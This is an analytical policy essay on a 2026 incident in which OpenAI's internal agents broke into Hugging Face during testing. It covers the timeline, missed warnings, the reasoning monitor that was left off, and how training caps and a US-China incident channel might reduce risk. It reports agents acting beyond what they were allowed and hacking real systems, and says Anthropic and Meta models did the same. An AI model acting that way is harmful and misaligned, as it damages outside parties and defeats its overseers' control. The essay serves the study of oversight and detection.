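The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how long a developer can overlook misbehaviour by its own systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
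|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents doing things that the company had not allowed |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation into a related fault, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | The agents begin to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
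| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it contacted Hugging Face about its own investigation.

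One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of the problem more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July investigation did not understand their significance. A warning that never reaches the decision-makers does not count as detection in the risk formula. OpenAI had also built a system to monitor its models' reasoning, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. It estimates that the version it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

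The main failure in this case was one of detection, and a promise from a rival would not have made OpenAI escalate those warnings or turn on the monitors. OpenAI blames its training, its safeguards and its handling of early signs, and does not mention competition. That omission is only weak evidence that the race played no part, because a company may not see or admit that it was in a hurry. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused some of its training even though its competitors had not agreed to do the same.

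The agents did the damage during testing. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm in training or internal tests, and that outside testers should therefore examine models during training. MIRI's cap limits training itself, so it would almost certainly have prevented OpenAI's internal model, which was similar in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

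### Sharing news of a failure

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September can spread knowledge after something goes wrong. Axios notes that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. They may have checked their own records more closely because of what happened to OpenAI. If reports of this kind raised other developers' chance of detecting misalignment from 60% to 80%, their risk would fall from 14% to 12% in an unrestrained race. It would fall from 9.2% to 5.6% if an agreement had already cut the chance of release after detection to 10%.

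The channel cannot transmit information that the responsible company does not have. OpenAI could not have told anyone in China before 20 July that its agents were behind the attack. But a government could also use the channel to ask questions. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have spent those four days suspecting a deliberate American attack. A direct enquiry could have prompted the US government to ask American AI companies to check their systems.

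How much other developers learn from an incident depends on what the report covers. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs in May and the alert in June, which OpenAI described in its own report. No outsider was asked to find out why OpenAI's staff had not acted on them. Other companies could learn more from that explanation than from the details of the attack, because their own staff may be overlooking similar signs. An agreement could require independent investigations to cover events from the first warning onward.

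Even a complete report comes only after a failure. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and OpenAI and its competitors had time to change their practices. A reporting channel would offer no protection if nobody could recover from a misaligned system's first visible failure.
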